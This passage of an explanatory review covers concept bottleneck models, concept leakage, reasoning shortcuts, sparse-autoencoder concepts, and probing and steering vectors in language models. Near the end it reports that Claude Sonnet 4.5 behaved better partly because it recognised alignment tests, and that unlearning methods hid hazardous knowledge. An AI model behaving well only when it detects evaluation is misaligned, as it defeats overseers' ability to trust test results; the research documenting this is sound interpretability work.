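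*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* instead penalizes all the information the concept layer carries about the input, with a weight β, and rewards its information about the output. This raised accuracy in most of the paper's comparisons. On the bird dataset, the joint model with probabilities improved from 0.708 to 0.727, and on a third dataset it improved from 0.797 to 0.860, nearly matching the unrestricted network's 0.866. A few results on the animal dataset were worse by about 0.01.

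Its experiments also showed less leakage, but the formula doesn't guarantee that. The bit that separates zebras from tigers is information about the output, which adds a reward of 1, and about the input, which adds a penalty of β. If β is less than 1, leaking that bit still improves the score. Almudévar and colleagues' penalty avoids this because it counts only the information the unit carries beyond its true concept, whether or not that information would help with the task.

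### Restricting which concepts reach which answers

Kalampalikis and colleagues restrict the connections in the network instead. The designer draws a graph of which concepts may influence each other and which may influence each answer, and the method deletes all other connections. In their clothing example, "clothes" leads to "tops", and "tops" leads to "T-shirt", "pullover" and "shirt", so a unit for shoes cannot affect the score for "T-shirt". The method also requires the model's probabilities for mutually exclusive concepts to add up to 1.

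This makes predictions easier to trace and correct, since a person who finds a wrong answer has to check only the concepts that lead to it. Correcting "clothes" can also update "tops" automatically. Kalampalikis and colleagues report that their models can avoid leakage without rounding.

However, someone has to know the graph or discover it from data, and deleting connections can't stop information from leaking through the ones that remain. "Stripes" should influence both "zebra" and "tiger", so the graph would keep both connections, and "stripes" outputs of 0.9 for one animal and 0.7 for the other would still separate them. The "tops" unit could distinguish T-shirts from pullovers in the same way. For incomplete concept lists, Kalampalikis and colleagues offer an optional side channel and discourage the model from relying on it too much.

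### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that designers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. Concept lists are usually incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. If "scales" is not on the list, a model that uses only the listed concepts can't identify reptiles reliably. The model lacks I(Y; X | C), the information the input still carries about the output once the concepts are known. This information can reach the second part of the model only through some form of leakage.

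The proposal is to allow what Espinosa Zarlenga calls benign leakage. Each concept's representation has one component that a correction overwrites and a residual that it leaves alone. Leakage is benign if two conditions hold:

- Sufficiency: the residuals contain the information about the output that is in the input but not in the true concepts.
- Localization: what a concept adds to the prediction is in the component that a correction overwrites.

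A model that distinguishes the zebras from the tigers could meet both conditions by outputting 1 for "stripes" on every picture and using a second number to encode which animal is shown. Setting "stripes" to 1 would then leave the model's predictions unchanged.

To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss that measures the model's error when every concept has its true value. For a concept embedding model, this lengthened training by only about 10%. The main experiment used the bird photographs with just 22 concepts, and compared a leaky model, which had 500 additional free units, with an independently trained bottleneck that had little leakage. The leaky model identified the species correctly in 73.3% of photographs and the bottleneck in 47.6%. Both predicted the concepts about equally well, but the leaky model benefited more from corrections.

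Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five largest weights that each model used for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five matched. Two bottlenecks that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.5, while a leaky model without the extra loss term shared only 2.0 with the comparison model. According to the paper, the well-trained leaky model therefore uses concepts much as the bottleneck does, so it is unclear in what sense the leaky model is less interpretable.

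We can't learn much about the free units from this comparison, though, because five hundred small weights can together matter more than five large ones. The leaky model's lead of almost 26 points suggests that the free units matter for many birds, and nobody knows what they represent.

### When a correct edit makes things worse

People will rarely correct every concept, so a model should also improve when they correct only some. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* that the two conditions for benign leakage don't ensure this. They constructed cases in which localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes, but correcting only some concepts increases the error by an arbitrarily large amount.

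A correction can do harm because the conditions restrict what the representations contain but not how the second part responds to new combinations. Suppose a knee model often misses bone spurs on blurred x-rays. If its residual contains information about blur, the second part can learn to raise the severity grade whenever it receives "no spur" and "blurred". When a radiologist then enters the missed spur, the combination of inputs is unlike anything in training. The model raises the grade for the spur and perhaps again for the blur, although the increase for blur served only to compensate for the missed spur.

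Verghese and colleagues tested this on birds with 80 different lists of 50 concepts each. They corrected the concepts in 512 random orders and called a state harmful if the average task loss was higher than before any corrections. Models with Espinosa Zarlenga's extra loss term did slightly better once all 50 concepts were correct, but 91.2% of the paths to that point passed through at least one harmful state. Less complete lists tended to produce more harm.

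Their remedy adds another penalty whenever correcting one more concept increases the loss. It reduced the share of harmful paths from 91.2% to 51.4% and the average worst increase in loss from 0.0054 to 0.0004, while species accuracy stayed at about 78%. The typical harm was small even before the remedy, and the 91.2% includes paths on which the loss rose only slightly. These figures are averages over all the pictures and a random order of corrections, so a radiologist who corrects the most suspicious finding on one x-ray could see a better or a worse result.

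### Accuracy and translation

There is a strong case for controlled leakage when users mainly want accurate predictions and the option to correct them. A birdwatcher, for example, has little use for a bottleneck model that is right less than half the time, even if its predictions are easy to interpret.

Extra information makes a concept unit a worse translation. When people read the "stripes" unit as "this animal has stripes", they discard the difference between 0.9 and 0.7, which determines the model's answer. The unit fails the test of purity even though its concept accuracy is perfect. Putting the extra information in a separate residual solves this problem. The unit can then represent only its named concept, and the residual shows which part of the computation people can't yet read. The translation is still partial, and its coverage is low if the model's answers depend heavily on the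 residual.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete list of concepts, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. This conflates two things people may want explained, the model's answer and the bird's actual species. If a bottleneck has no leakage, its concept values account for everything that went into its answer, even a wrong one, but not for why the bird belongs to its species. If the model leaks, they may not account for either.

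Successful corrections are also weaker evidence of translation than they appear. Another of Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments trained an ordinary network with no loss for predicting concepts. During training, the method wrote the true concept values into some of the network's units and measured the task loss. The network learned to benefit from corrections, and the chosen units came to predict their concepts moderately well, with an average area under the ROC curve of about 0.81. The network could therefore use a concept when a person supplied it, although its own values for that concept were often unreliable. People who want to learn what a model has represented need information to flow from the model to them.

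Researchers can use leakage as a clue in that task. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest comparing how well the probabilities and the yes-or-no values predict the output. A large difference may mean that the concepts are irrelevant, as with the fours and fives, or that experts should split one of them into finer concepts. For the zebras and tigers, someone who looked at the pictures behind the 0.9s and the 0.7s would soon notice that the model needs a concept for colour. With an unfamiliar medical image, the same comparison would show that something is missing, but experts would still have to work out what.

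## Can a model score every concept correctly and still mean something else?

A unit can match every label for a concept without detecting the concept, because it tracks something else that coincides with the labels in the available data. Such a spurious concept differs from a leaky one, such as a "stripes" unit that detects stripes but also carries other information. Concept accuracy can't reveal a spurious concept because it only measures agreement with the labels.

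### Looking at the wrong part of the bird

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) examined the bird and x-ray models of Koh and colleagues. For the bird models, it used saliency maps to show which pixels most affect each concept unit. Even in pictures where the models predicted the concepts correctly, the maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg colour" did not highlight the leg.

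Both joint and independent training gave this result. Independent training fits the concept units only to the concept labels, so training to predict the species can't be the whole explanation. The species-wide labels are a more likely cause, because a bird is labeled as having "black wings" if its species usually has them.

Suppose crows and two other species are the only birds labelled black-winged. A unit that identifies these three species by their beaks and outlines will match every label. A unit that detects wing colour will do worse, because it can't classify a crow whose wings are out of view. Training therefore favours the species detector, but that detector would still classify a crow with white wings as black-winged.

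The x-ray models gave clearer evidence that a concept's name can be misleading. Margeloiu and colleagues trained models with only one concept each and measured the error in the predicted severity grade. Predicting the grade from the true value of a single concept gave errors of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained models had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts. The single unit had become something close to a severity score, regardless of which finding it was named after.

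Saliency maps are weaker evidence, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing methods are poorly suited to concept bottlenecks. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) found that concepts with similar predicted values often had similar maps. In one model, "brown upperparts", "striped breast" and "bill shorter than head" had much the same map for one sparrow. Someone who saw only the map for "striped breast" might think the unit relied on the right part of the image, without knowing that the map for the bill concept highlighted the same part.

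The bird results may also reflect the dataset more than bottleneck models in general. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) points out that labels for individual pictures can mark a concept as present only when it is visible. Predicting the colour of hidden wings then does not improve a unit's accuracy. But if black wings and black tails always appear together, a tail detector will match even perfect labels for black wings as well as a wing detector does.

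### Representation integrity

In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue (2026) masked the parts of a hummingbird that were relevant to certain concepts, which should have lowered the scores for those concepts. Several scores rose instead. Two of the four concept predictions they show became wrong, but the model still named the species correctly.

To find out how a network supports its concepts, they looked at its filters, the pattern detectors in an image network. They sorted the filters of one layer into 16 groups with similar responses and measured how strongly each filter correlated with each concept's labels. From this they computed three scores:

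- Group coherence measures whether the filters in a group favour the same concept. For each filter, it divides the correlation with the group's main concept by the filter's highest correlation with any concept. It then averages the results.
- Concept coverage is the share of a concept's relevant filters that sit in a single group. If ten filters are relevant to "black wings" and four of them are in its main group, coverage is 0.4.
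- The concept integrity score is the square root of coherence times coverage, so it is high only when both are.

On birds, a standard bottleneck had a coherence of 0.61 and a coverage of 0.41, which gives an integrity score of 0.50. A concept embedding model, which represents each concept as a vector, predicted slightly more concepts correctly but had an integrity score of 0.36. Concept accuracy and integrity can therefore rank two models differently.

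Huang and colleagues also trained a standard bottleneck with an added term that makes filters respond alike within a group and differently across groups. They then masked the backgrounds of the test pictures in three datasets.

| Dataset | Model | Integrity score | Accuracy | Accuracy, background masked | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Standard bottleneck | 0.50 | 65.3% | 36.0% | 45% |
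| Birds | Concept embeddings | 0.36 | 68.8% | 35.4% | 49% |
| Birds | With added term | 0.62 | 68.7% | 40.2% | 42% |
| Animals | Standard bottleneck | 0.41 | 75.4% | 45.2% | 40% |
| Animals | Concept embeddings | 0.35 | 77.4% | 37.1% | 52% |
| Animals | With added term | 0.44 | 75.9% | 54.2% | 29% |
| Faces | Standard bottleneck | 0.34 | 51.2% | 30.0% | 41% |
| Faces | Concept embeddings | 0.37 | 53.2% | 26.8% | 50% |
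| Faces | With added term | 0.40 | 53.2% | 37.0% | 30% |

The model with the added term had the highest integrity score and the smallest drop in accuracy on every dataset. The pattern is less clear for the other two models, since on faces the concept embedding model had a higher score than the standard bottleneck but lost more accuracy. Some of the loss in every row may come from the masking, because the models had not trained on pictures without backgrounds.

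Huang and colleagues also replaced the predicted concepts with true values in one test and wrong values in another. If a model relies on its concepts, true values should improve its answers and wrong values should worsen them. The concept embedding model responded less in both tests than the model with the added term, which suggests that its answers depended less on the concept values. But the standard bottleneck, which had a lower integrity score than the model with the added term, gained at least as much from true values. All these results come from single training runs, and Huang and colleagues claim only an association between integrity and behaviour.

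A high integrity score is not a reason to trust a concept's name. The score depends on the same labels as concept accuracy, so filters that recognize crows by their outline would correlate with the species-wide label for "black wings" and could form a coherent group. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that shortcuts and co-occurring concepts can produce high scores. Masking the background wouldn't reveal this error either, because the outline belongs to the bird. Masking the wings and checking whether the "black wings" score falls would be more informative.

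### Right answers from wrong concepts

Labelling every concept in every picture is expensive, so some models learn their concepts from the output labels alone. In a neuro-symbolic model, a neural network predicts the concepts and a logical rule computes the output from them. Researchers hope that only the intended concepts will produce the right outputs. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) analyses what it calls reasoning shortcuts, in which a model fits the training outputs as well as possible but its concepts differ from the intended ones.

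The simplest example has two yes-or-no concepts, c₁ and c₂, and the rule "output = c₁ XOR c₂", which gives 1 if exactly one concept is true. If the network gets both concepts wrong every time, the rule still gives the correct output, because flipping both inputs doesn't change the result of XOR.

| True c₁, c₂ | Correct output | Predicted c₁, c₂ | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
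| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The network's outputs are all correct even though its concepts are all wrong. A larger dataset wouldn't help, because the table already covers all possible cases. A better network wouldn't help either, because this one already has a perfect score.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces such shortcuts to symmetries in the rule, meaning changes to the concepts that leave every output the same. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) gives an example from driving. If a car must stop whenever it sees a pedestrian or a red light, a model that confuses the two will still stop at the right times. Marconato and colleagues imagine reusing those concepts in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency. The ambulance could hit pedestrians that the model classified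 as red lights.

The number of possible mistakes can be counted. Let g be a combination of true concepts, α(g) the combination the network predicts, and β the rule. The network fits the training data perfectly if

β(α(g)) = β(g)

for every g that appears in the data. In the XOR example, two of the four possible predictions give the right output for each g. There are therefore 2⁴ = 16 ways to fit the data, and 15 of them are shortcuts.

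Marconato and colleagues also tested a model on real driving scenes with 21 concepts, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed and false detections. Without concept labels, the model scored 0.71 for the driving actions and 0.39 for the concepts. With concept labels, the concept score rose to 0.61 and the action score fell slightly to 0.68. A user who judged the model without concept labels by its driving decisions would have trusted its explanations too much.

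### What makes a concept identifiable?

A concept is identifiable if the data and the assumptions about the model leave only one meaning for it. Marconato and colleagues show that the number of remaining meanings depends on the rule, the combinations of concepts in the data, the training objective and the structure of the network. The XOR example shows how changing each of these can reduce that number.

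If the designer makes the network predict each concept from its own part of the picture, the prediction for c₁ can't depend on c₂. Only 2 of the 16 possibilities then remain, the correct one and the one that flips both concepts, and one picture with a label for c₁ is enough to rule out the flip. Without the restriction, that label would settle only one of the four rows. The designer would need a label for c₁ in every row, and the output would then determine c₂.

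A second task can replace some of these labels. If the model must also predict "c₁ AND c₂" from the same concepts, it can no longer flip both, because when both are true, the flipped values would give 0 instead of 1. But an unrestricted network could still swap c₁ and c₂, since swapping them doesn't change the answer to either task.

Another common remedy is to train the model to reconstruct the picture from its concepts and separate variables for style. This prevents the model from merging two different combinations into one, because merging them would lose information, but it doesn't prevent the flip, because the flip loses no information.

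These remedies worked to different degrees in experiments. Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of neuro-symbolic model on the XOR of three concepts, and every model that fit the data had learned a shortcut. When they made each predicted concept depend only on its own true concept, no model learned a shortcut. This result depends on having three concepts. If one shared network predicts all three, it must flip all of them or none, and flipping all three changes the output. With only two concepts, flipping both would leave the output unchanged, so a model could still learn that shortcut.

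In a test with a few pairs of handwritten digits, models that learned to predict only the sum had concept scores of about zero. Models that learned both the sum and the product scored at least 0.98. When the training data contained only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, no single remedy was enough for any of the three kinds of model, but some combinations of remedies worked well.

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, extended the theory to models that learn the rule as well, as concept bottleneck models do. They proved that training recovers the intended concepts and rule if five conditions hold:

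- Each picture contains enough information to determine its true concepts.
- The true concepts determine the output.
- The model fits the training outputs as well as possible.
- The second part of the model can't become more confident by receiving a mixture of concept combinations instead of a single one.
- No unintended pairing of definite concepts with a definite rule also fits the training data.

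The guarantee allows a model to learn the concepts in a different order or with their values renamed, as long as the learned rule compensates, so a model that flips both XOR concepts counts as correct. Its units have no names until someone compares them with labelled examples, which would reveal that both are reversed. In a bottleneck whose units were named from the start, the same flip would make both names wrong.

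The fifth condition holds when a model learns to add two digits from all possible pairs, using the same network to read each digit. If both pictures show the digit d, the sum is 2d, so the network has to read each as d. The condition fails when the model has to predict only whether the sum is odd or even, since the network can then ignore everything about a digit except whether it is odd. There are many more unintended solutions when the model also has to learn the rule. Bortolotti and colleagues count about 100,000 for this task even when the digits run only from 0 to 4.

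In the experiments, most models learned good concepts for addition. On the odd-or-even task, the models scored at least 0.90 on the output, but their concept scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.49. Even a model that already had the correct rule reached a concept score of only 0.43.

Concept labels did not fully solve the problem. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a bottleneck on pairs of digits in which an even digit never came before an odd one. One way to fit these pairs is to treat each odd digit as 1 and each even digit as 0, then subtract the second from the first. This method fails when an even digit comes before an odd one. On such pairs, the model scored 0.01 without extra labels and 0.40 with labels for all the concepts. It reached 0.97 only when they also trained its second part directly on true concepts and their outputs.

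The theory also helps explain the bird results. Full concept labels remove all ambiguity only if the training data include every combination of concepts. When all birds of a species share the same labels, 200 species can show at most 200 combinations of the 112 attributes, and a model can reproduce every label by recognizing the species. The first condition also fails whenever a wing is out of view. To trust the name "black wings", someone would need pictures in which wing colour varies within a species, such as crows with white wings.

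### Concepts chosen by a language model

Label-free bottlenecks don't need people to label images with concepts. A language model receives the names of the classes and lists concepts that might distinguish them, such as "a long tail" or "webbed feet". An image-text model, usually CLIP, then scores every picture for every concept. CLIP turns pictures and phrases into vectors in the same space, and the score measures how similar the directions of the two vectors are. The designer trains a concept layer on top of an existing image network to reproduce these scores, and then trains a linear classifier to predict the class from the layer's outputs.

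Each step can give a unit a misleading name. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) found that language models suggested concepts such as "warm to the touch" and "medical report" for photographs of skin lesions. Neither is visible in the pictures, so a unit with either name must be responding to something else. CLIP may also score individual pictures incorrectly, even for visible concepts.

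*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) tests whether the concept scores matter by shuffling the concept labels among the training pictures, so that a picture of a dog might get the labels of a picture of a truck. Each concept stays as common as before and still occurs with the same other concepts, but its labels no longer carry information about the pictures. A model whose answers depend on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than guessing.

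With the concepts shuffled, two bottlenecks that pass only yes-or-no values to the classifier scored 1.0% on a dataset with 100 classes, where guessing gives 1% accuracy. The label-free bottleneck scored 65.3%, slightly more than the 64.8% it reached with the original scores. Park had to turn off the method's quality filter for this test because the filter would have removed every shuffled concept. It can therefore reject labels that have nothing to do with the pictures. But the result shows that the classifier can be accurate without meaningful concepts, so its high accuracy is no evidence that the names are right.

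Correcting the concepts gave similar evidence. After Park set 50 randomly chosen concepts to the values CLIP had assigned, the label-free model's accuracy fell from 64.8% to 61.2%, while the accuracy of a standard bottleneck with yes-or-no concepts rose from 62.0% to 64.0%.

But passing the shuffling test isn't enough to justify a unit's name. A "black wings" unit that really detects species would pass it, because shuffling also destroys the link between the labels and the species. In Park's experiment, the original labels came from CLIP, so a model could pass by reproducing CLIP's mistakes.

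### Roman law and random strings

Tapli and colleagues found that a bottleneck could classify objects using random strings as concepts, and they got a similar result with terms from Roman law such as "jurisprudentes". This is possible because the concept layer and the classifier combine into a single matrix. If a picture's activation is a, the concept layer multiplies it by a matrix W₁ and the classifier multiplies the result by another matrix W₂, so the output is W₂W₁a = Wa, where W = W₂W₁. With enough concepts, some choice of W₂ will produce almost any W the classifier needs, whatever W₁ represents.

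Putting a nonlinear step before the concepts prevents this shortcut. Even then, the model with random strings reached about 60% accuracy on a 100-class task, compared with about 85% for the model with relevant concepts. A large drop in accuracy with random strings shows that relevant concepts help the model, but not that each unit represents the concept it is named after.

Tapli and colleagues also propose a way to reject bad concept lists before training. For each picture, they take the 100 concepts that an image-text model scores highest, convert the scores to probabilities, and compute the entropy. Entropy is low when a few concepts stand out and reaches its maximum, ln 100 or about 4.61, when all 100 are equally likely. For pictures of everyday objects, the entropy was 3.66 with concepts from a language model, 4.50 with concepts from Roman law, and 4.57 with random strings.

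For birds, the difference was much smaller. The attributes people chose had an entropy of 4.31, compared with 4.49 for the Roman law list. The test can identify a list that is irrelevant to the pictures, but it is little help in determining whether a particular unit responds to curved beaks. The small difference also suggests that image-text models may not recognize fine details well enough to label them reliably.

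### Concepts taken from the network itself

De Santis and colleagues start from the concepts that a trained network already seems to use. They find candidate concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. This helps because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, and the network may represent more concepts than it has units.

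The autoencoder turns an activation a into a longer list h of non-negative numbers, one per direction, and then tries to rebuild a from them:

h = ReLU(W_E(a − b) + d)

â = W_D h + b

W_E and W_D are learned matrices, b and d are learned lists of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimizes

‖a − â‖² + λ × (sum of the numbers in h)

averaged over the training pictures. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second favours using few directions. For example, the autoencoder could build the activation (3, 4) from the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), using amounts of 3 and 4 that add up to 7. If the dictionary also contains (0.6, 0.8), it can use that direction alone, with an amount of 5. The penalty therefore favours a dictionary with a direction for each pattern that recurs in the activations. Nothing in the formula requires such a pattern to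 match a human concept.

The method turns these directions into a bottleneck in four steps:

1. It discards directions that are rarely active and have almost no effect on the network's performance.
2. GPT-4.1, a language model that can also process images, receives ten pictures that strongly activate a direction and ten that don't, and suggests a name for the difference.
3. GPT-4.1 labels the named concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 pictures.
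4. A new concept layer learns to predict these labels from the original network's activations, and a linear classifier predicts the class from the concepts.

Naming and labelling cost about $0.16 per concept, or a little over $400 for the 2,648 concepts that De Santis and colleagues used for ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs.

To compare methods fairly, they limited how many concepts could contribute to an answer. In the results below, an average of five concepts accounted for at least 95% of the total contribution to a class's score.

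| Model | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| Bottleneck from the network's own concepts | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| Label-free bottleneck | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |

A bottleneck built from the network's own concepts was much more accurate than one built from a language model's guesses, but it still scored three to seven points below the original network. The named concepts therefore miss some of what the original network uses. Even if their accuracy were equal, the bottleneck might reach the same answers for different reasons, because its concept layer learns from GPT-4.1's labels rather than from the autoencoder's directions. De Santis and colleagues chose this design because they regard each name as only a hypothesis about what a direction represents. Training on the labels makes the new units more likely to match their names,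 but it is less certain that they correspond to anything in the original network.

They also replaced the names with random words. On birds, the real concepts gave higher accuracy than the random words when three to five concepts explained each answer. With ten or more, random words did about as well, so accuracy was no longer evidence for the names.

An earlier method did even worse on this test. It assigns each concept to certain classes and looks for it only in pictures of those classes. With random words as concepts, it came close to the original network's accuracy on birds while using only one or two concepts per answer. If a concept is marked as present in only one class, learning the concept is nearly the same as learning the class. Labels that people write for a whole species cause the same problem. When De Santis and colleagues had the method check every picture for every concept,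 its accuracy dropped substantially with both real and random concepts.

The new concept layer agreed fairly well with GPT-4.1 on test pictures, with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.90 for birds, 0.81 for skin lesions and 0.89 for ImageNet. For the worst tenth of the skin concepts, it was only 0.67. These figures measure how well the layer learned GPT-4.1's labels, not whether the labels are correct. De Santis and colleagues say the field still has no systematic way to check whether a model has learned a concept as intended.

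Some of the concepts their skin-lesion model relied on to recognize ordinary moles had doubtful names that referred to skin tone. De Santis and colleagues think the highlighting they added to show GPT-4.1 where a direction was active had slightly changed the look of the skin around the moles, and that GPT-4.1 overinterpreted the change.

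## What do concept vectors show about language models?

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. Each layer produces a separate activation for every token. Researchers make a concept vector as before, by training a probe or taking a difference of means, but they use two sets of contrasting texts instead of pictures. For example, one set might contain answers that mention the Golden Gate Bridge and the other answers that don't.

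Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, a benchmark for such methods, use the resulting vector in two ways. If w is the vector, scaled to length 1, and h is the activation at a token, then

detection score = h · w

steered activation = h + αw

To detect a concept, researchers compute the score at every token and use the highest as the score for the whole text, so one mention of the bridge in a long answer is enough for detection. To steer the model, they add the vector to its activations while it writes, with α setting the strength. A model steered towards the bridge may mention it in an answer about cooking. Steering moves the activations much further along the vector than TCAV does, and people can read the effect in the model's text.

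### Are concepts directions?

Both uses rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents a concept as a direction in its activations. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes a strong form, which covers every feature a network uses, from a weak form, which covers some.

Good evidence supports the weak form. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists sentiment, gender, truthfulness and refusal among the features that researchers have predicted from a single direction, and notes that pushing activations along such directions reliably changes the matching behaviour. It also makes sense for networks to use directions, because much of what a layer does is multiply its input by weights and add constants, and those operations can easily read or shift a direction. But the same paper calls the strong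 form "almost certainly false" for transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

The survey gives the days of the week as a counterexample, because language models arrange them in a circle. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle, and v is the vector from Monday to Tuesday. On Friday's side of the circle, the next day is in roughly the opposite direction, so adding v to Friday gives a point closest to Thursday rather than Saturday. This means no single vector can move every day to the next one. Concepts with a less regular structure may also need more than one dimension. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which refusal and truthfulness each take up several dimensions.

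A linear probe may read a concept poorly even when the model represents it as a direction. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes between representing features linearly and being able to read them linearly. A layer with 1,000 numbers has room for only 1,000 perpendicular directions but far more nearly perpendicular ones. If a model uses nearly perpendicular directions, each concept adds a little noise to the readings of the others. The paper proves that the number of linearly readable features a layer can store still grows exponentially with its number of neurons, though nonlinear decoding does better.

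Another problem is that the angle between two concept vectors can depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular. If we double the first number in every activation and halve the weights that read it, the network's outputs stay the same, but the vectors become (2, 1) and (2, −1), whose cosine similarity is 0.6. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ in the representations they treat as the same.

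### Can a probe learn the task by itself?

Three claims about a concept vector need separate tests: that the concept can be decoded from the activations, that the model uses it, and that moving the activations along the vector changes only that concept. People often treat these claims as one.

A powerful enough probe can learn the answers itself, so high probe accuracy alone doesn't establish the first claim. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For a control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same 45 part-of-speech tags, so "cat" might always count as a verb. ELMo can't have learned these random tags, so a probe that predicts them must have memorized which word goes with which tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags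 minus its accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real task, but the large neural network could have reached its score mostly by memorizing words. In the task of finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a neural probe scored slightly higher on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

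Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may do better on the first layer simply because each word's identity is easier to read from it.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but objects to using the control task as one. In real English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best possible model for the control task therefore only memorizes each word's tag, which makes the task unlike any real question about language.

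Control tasks also depend on the same words recurring in the training and test data. If researchers gave random labels to whole statements and tested a probe on new statements, every probe would score about 50%, however powerful it was. For concepts such as truthfulness, which apply to whole statements, testing the probe on a different kind of text is more informative.

### Does the model use what a probe can read?

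A model may represent things that its task doesn't require. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tests this with a model trained to judge how pairs of sentences relate, using only pairs in the past tense. Tense can't help with this task because it never varies. If a probe can still read tense from the trained model, the probe's accuracy doesn't show what the model needs for its judgements.

A more direct test is to erase the direction and see whether behaviour changes. For a vector v of length 1, the erased activation is

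h′ = h − (h · v)v

If h is (2, 1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then h · v is 2, and subtracting 2v from h gives h′ = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along v. Researchers erase v in this way for every input, run the later layers on the edited activations, and compare the change in behaviour with the change from erasing a random direction.

A large change is evidence that the model was using something along that direction. If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret, because the same concept may also lie along other directions, as the motifs did in Yang and Mahony's DNA networks.

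Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, ran a similar test on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They suppressed a direction by steering against it, which can go further than setting it to zero. The model answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. Steering against a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

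This is strong evidence that the refusal feature contributed to the wrong answers, and that the model could still produce the right ones. Goel and colleagues present the work as preliminary, and their accuracy figures don't measure what else the suppression changed, such as how the model responds to other requests.

A steering vector has also helped researchers to interpret a safety test. In Anthropic's alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour was 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) reports that the rate rose to roughly 8% when researchers subtracted a vector for "this is an evaluation" from the model's activations. The model's good behaviour had depended partly on recognizing the tests. The rate outside tests may not be 8%, however, because nobody knows whether subtracting the vector removed all of that recognition or whether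 it also changed something else.

Changed behaviour doesn't prove the information is gone, either. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested lowered the models' scores but appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

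### Detection and steering compared

The third claim, that steering changes only the intended concept, is the hardest to test because so many other things could change. *AxBench* checks two of them, whether the answer still follows the user's instruction and whether it is fluent. A language model rates each steered answer from 0 to 2 on each of these and on whether it includes the concept. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so one low rating pulls it down, and a model that only repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" would score badly. Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2, while 2, 2 and 0 give 0.

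Wu and colleagues tested two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models from Google, with 500 concepts per layer and 144 training texts per concept, half of which contained the concept. The detection test included texts made deliberately difficult by using a related word in a different sense. For the concept "rivers", such a text might use "bank" to mean a place that lends money. For steering, they gave each model ten instructions per concept, used five to choose the best strength α, and scored the answers to the other five.

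A difference of means was among the best methods for detecting concepts. For steering, prompting the model to include the concept worked best, and fine-tuning the model came second. The only activation-editing method competitive with these two was Wu and colleagues' own ReFT-r1, which trains a single direction for detection and steering together. Sparse autoencoders did worse than ReFT-r1 and the difference of means on both tasks.

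A vector that detects a concept well may therefore not steer the model well. This fits the earlier finding on images that a probe can separate examples well while pointing in the wrong direction. But prompting's advantage at steering matters less to people who want to understand a model, because a prompt can make the model write about bridges without revealing anything about where or how the model represents them.

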